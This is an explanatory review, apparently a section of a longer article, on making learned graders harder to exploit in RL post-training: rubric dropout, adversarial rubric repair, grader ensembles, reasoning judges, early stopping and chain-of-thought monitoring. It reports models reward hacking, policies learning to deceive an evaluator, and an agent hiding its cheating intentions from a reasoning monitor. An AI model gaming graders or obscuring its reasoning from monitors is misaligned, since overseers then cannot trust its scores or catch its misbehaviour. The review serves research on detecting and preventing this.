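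The experiment shows that such effects can occur in realistic programming tasks, but not how common they are, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and selected tasks where the tricks would work. The grader was also a set of tests rather than a learned model, and the cheating was blatant. A policy that learns to write long medical answers for a lenient judge may never produce anything it would associate with cheating, so the experiment leaves open whether that kind of reward hacking spreads in the same way.

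## What makes a learned grader harder to exploit?

A stronger judge makes fewer errors that a policy can exploit, and a transformation that flattens high scores reduces the reward a policy gets from exploiting them, but neither eliminates the errors. Developers can also change the criteria, use several graders, devote more compute to each score, or limit how far training goes.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

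A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria each time a prompt comes up, and general criteria such as "well organized" appear in the rubrics of many prompts. A policy may earn credit on all of those prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. At a dropout rate of 50%, a rubric with 30 criteria scores the responses on 15 of them, and on a new random 15 when the prompt comes up again. All the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so that none gets a higher score just because its criteria were easier. The judge still assesses the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no grading compute.

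They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to separate test prompts from HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science). The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, which is too expensive for grading every training response. The table shows the highest score the stronger judge gave in each run and the average score it gave late in training (steps 400 to 600).

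| Model | Dropout | Medicine: highest | Late | Science: highest | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | None | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| | 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| | 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | None | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| | 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
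| | 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. On science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The difference persisted when the team extended these runs to two full passes through the data. At step 600, the training judge gave credit where the stronger judge did not on 34.7% of the science criteria with dropout, compared with 43.4% without it.

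The gains in medicine are no larger than the variation between runs. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The table shows the better of the two dropout runs. The science gains of more than 6 points for the largest model are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

Yang, Guo and colleagues recommend dropout rates between 30% and 50%. They tried five rates from 20% to 60% with the largest model on medical prompts, and the scores late in training were, in order, 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7. Only the 60% run scored below the run without dropout, which scored 28.2, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. But the 40% run scored lower than the 20% run, so the best rate can't be determined from these runs.

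The mathematics shows which tricks dropout could discourage. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ for the difference between a response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. If each criterion has an independent chance $f$ of being left out, the response's advantage before any division has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2.$$

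Dropout multiplies a response's mean advantage by a constant, so a trick is rewarded as much on average, relative to other behaviour, as it would be without dropout. The only other effect of dropout is to add noise, which is largest relative to the mean when the advantage depends on one criterion. With equal weights and a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the advantage equals its mean for a response that beats its group on a single criterion, and is 32% of the mean for one that beats its group equally on ten.

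By this reasoning, dropout does not protect against a mistake that the judge repeats across many criteria. If the judge credits any confident claim, a confident response scores above its group across the whole rubric, and its advantage is among the least noisy. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. The team therefore tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the second medical run of each method on the 4-billion-parameter model. In the first runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

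### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in a rubric before training and repairs them, which dropout does not do. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full credit.

In the RubricArmor method, one model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion in the rubric but fail the task. The attack succeeds if the training judge gives the answer full marks and another judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the criteria. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

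In a test of the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini used them to pick the better of two responses, where the better one was already known. It picked correctly in 70.1% of cases with rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt, and in 77.1% with RubricArmor's. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

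The team then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from each method. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average scores on HealthBench-Hard. In each column, the third row gives the best result from three other ways of generating rubrics.

| Rubrics | AlpacaEval: Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | HealthBench-Hard: Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
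|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 25.2 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| Single attempt | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| Best other method | 22.8 | 32.4 | 42.2 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| RubricArmor | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor came first in every column, but it beat the best alternative by at most 1.5 points. The results are also only indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. The team didn't track the training score against a stronger judge over time, and the benchmark judge, GPT-4.1, belongs to the same family as the training judge and may share its errors.

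Each successful round takes at least six model calls, but a developer runs the process only once per prompt, before training starts. The repairs can't correct a judge that applies good criteria too leniently. The same model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so any defect it misses will stay in the rubric.

### Updating the grader during training

An attacker can only guess what a policy will learn to do, so some methods revise the rubrics during training, using the policy's actual responses. When criteria no longer separate the responses, *RARE* (2026) replaces them with checks of the differences that remain, and rescores the same responses before the update. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer and the policy together, updating both in each step, so that the criteria become finer as the policy improves. It reports better results than with fixed rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive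 Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains both, and divides the updates between them according to how informative the rewards are.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown, whereas an attacker can look for faults in advance. The two approaches can be combined, but revising rubrics during training brings a further risk. Suppose a rubric writer earns reward for criteria that separate responses, and the responses to a prompt differ mainly in their use of headings. The writer proposes a criterion about headings because it separates them perfectly, and the policy learns to add headings. The writer and the policy both score well, but the answers are no more accurate. Over many rounds, the grader and the policy can drift together, away from what users want.

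The risk of exploitation is greater if one model writes both the criteria and the answers, because anything it doesn't know will be missing from both. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project from *EvoRubrics*, trains one model this way but keeps the basic rubrics, the grader, and the model that checks new criteria fixed. These fixed parts limit drift, though the trained model can still exploit their errors.

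Changing the criteria also makes the training score harder to interpret. If a developer replaces a criterion that every response meets with one that half of them meet, the average score falls even though the responses are the same. The developer therefore needs a fixed set of prompts and rubrics to measure progress.

Developers can update a reward model in a similar way, by collecting the policy's newest responses, having people compare them, and retraining the reward model. Once the policy starts padding its answers, for example, the new comparisons can train the reward model to score padding lower. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this about once a week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each round needs new labels that contain information the grader lacks. If the old grader labels the new responses, its replacement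 will learn the same errors.

### Using several graders

If graders make different mistakes, a response that fools one will usually not fool the others, so averaging their scores should make exploitation harder. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this with reward models and found that groups worked better than single models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs. But some forms of reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar errors.

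A formula shows how much shared errors limit the benefit. Suppose the errors of $J$ judges have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, averaging the judges then reduces the variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent judges, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. In a test with real models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

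If a developer picks whichever of $K$ candidate responses has the highest average score from a panel of judges, that score will tend to be too high. Leaving aside any error that affects all responses to the prompt equally, the average overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ if large errors are rare enough, where $v$ reflects the variance of the panel's average error. Replacing one judge with a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges lowers this limit by only 18%, at four times the grading cost.

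Afrin and Shihab also had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used judges to choose among them. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference within the margin of error. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems. Using the judges' lowest score or weighting the judges by their errors did not clearly improve on the plain average.

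Disagreement between judges can warn a developer about errors that only some of them make. But if every judge overrates confident answers by two points, their scores are the same as if those answers were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can tell these cases apart, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as verified answers or human assessments.

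Training also puts more pressure on a panel than choosing from a fixed set of candidates does. The limit on overrating can hold when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors still average zero after each adaptation. A policy that has learned to trigger an error the graders share breaks this condition. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), rewards from several evaluators were smoother than those from one, but late in training they kept rising while true accuracy on mathematics problems fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

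*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ways to combine several reward models using less compute. The models can share one large network and differ only in their final layer or in small sets of added weights. Another method averages the weights of several models into one, so each score takes only one pass. However, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models with a common base will share more of their errors.

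### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the judge harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, as the true evaluator and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used these judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect, and how GPT-OSS-120B's score for the policies changed.

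| Training judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

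The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the five, yet policies trained with it avoided the fall. Reasoning alone did not prevent failure, since the reasoning judge trained without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning failed like the others.

The reasoning judges had brought the training score and the evaluator's score closer together, but both scores were wrong. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the evaluator. All 100 responses they inspected from one policy used the same deceptive approach, and GPT-OSS-120B kept accepting it even after they added specific warnings to its instructions. The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares responses in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

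Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning per score at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. Low effort led to severe reward hacking, and medium effort was better but generally not as good as high effort. One pass through *DeepSeekMath*'s training questions needs about nine million scores, which at high effort would take about 9 billion tokens of reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues hosted the judge on 32 graphics processors, as many as they used to train the policy, for about 120 hours. Judges that compared responses in pairs made training take about six times as long.

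### Limiting how far training goes

A KL penalty is the same whether a change in the policy improves its responses or exploits an error, and some exploits require very little change. In the earlier example, raising the share of responses that contain "I have checked this result" from 2% to 100% adds about 3.9 ($\ln 50$) to the divergence. At *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty for this is 0.16 points of reward, while the average reward rises by 0.49.

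Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their largest immediate-score judge, and the policy exploited the judge in every run. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. But a stronger penalty improved the win rate in one of Fu and colleagues' runs, so the penalty can delay the damage in a run of fixed length.

Early stopping is more direct. The developer regularly scores the policy with a grader that plays no part in training and keeps the version that scored best. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, early stopping would have helped much more than dropout. Without dropout, the largest model reached 67.5 on science at its best, whereas with 50% dropout it averaged 57.4 late in training. Adding dropout raised the best score only to 69.8. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.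 Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal based on the policy's own probabilities, which could help the developer decide when to stop with less computation.

Early stopping fails if the held-out grader misses the problem. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the deceptive policies rose until the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop. Held-out graders can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

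A held-out grader becomes less independent each time a developer acts on its scores. Suppose 30 versions of a policy are equally good, and the grader's scores for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring version will look about 2 points better than it is. If the developer compares ten training designs, with 30 versions of each, the highest-scoring of the 300 will look almost 3 points better than it is.

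Repeatable errors are worse, because the developer will tend to keep policies that exploit errors both graders share. Using the same held-out scores to choose the rubric, the dropout rate and the stopping point amounts to a second, slower round of training against the held-out grader. To check the final policy, the developer needs verified answers, human assessments or a reference panel that has not influenced any of these choices.

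### Whether to show the grader the policy's reasoning

Many policies write out their reasoning before the final answer, and a grader that reads this reasoning can detect cheating that is hard to see in the answer. For example, a program that recognizes the test inputs may look like ordinary code, but the policy may have noted in its reasoning that the tests use the same five lists every time. The grader could then refuse to reward the program. However, the policy can avoid this penalty by either not cheating or not mentioning it. If undetected cheating still earns reward, the policy may earn more by continuing to cheat and leaving it out of the reasoning.

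In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on programming tasks and had another model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. This caught more cheating than reading the agent's actions alone. When they also penalized the agent for suspicious reasoning, it learned under strong training pressure to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat, which removed the best way to detect the cheating.

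The alternative is to use the reasoning only for monitoring. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the policy's reasoning during training. Developers can break such a rule by accident, as happened when graders saw the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's analysis presents evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). A brief or weak influence on the reward may therefore do less harm than the deliberate penalty in the 2025 experiment.

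Hiding the reasoning from the grader only partly shields it from training, because basic GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring response, including the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scales it studied did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that reason longer tend to be easier to monitor.

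Hiding the reasoning also means that the grader will reward some cheating it could have caught. Developers can still use some of the information in the reasoning by using the monitor to find faults in the grader. If the reasoning shows that a policy has memorized the five test lists, they can generate new lists for every run. Memorizing then no longer raises the score, so the policy gains nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning.
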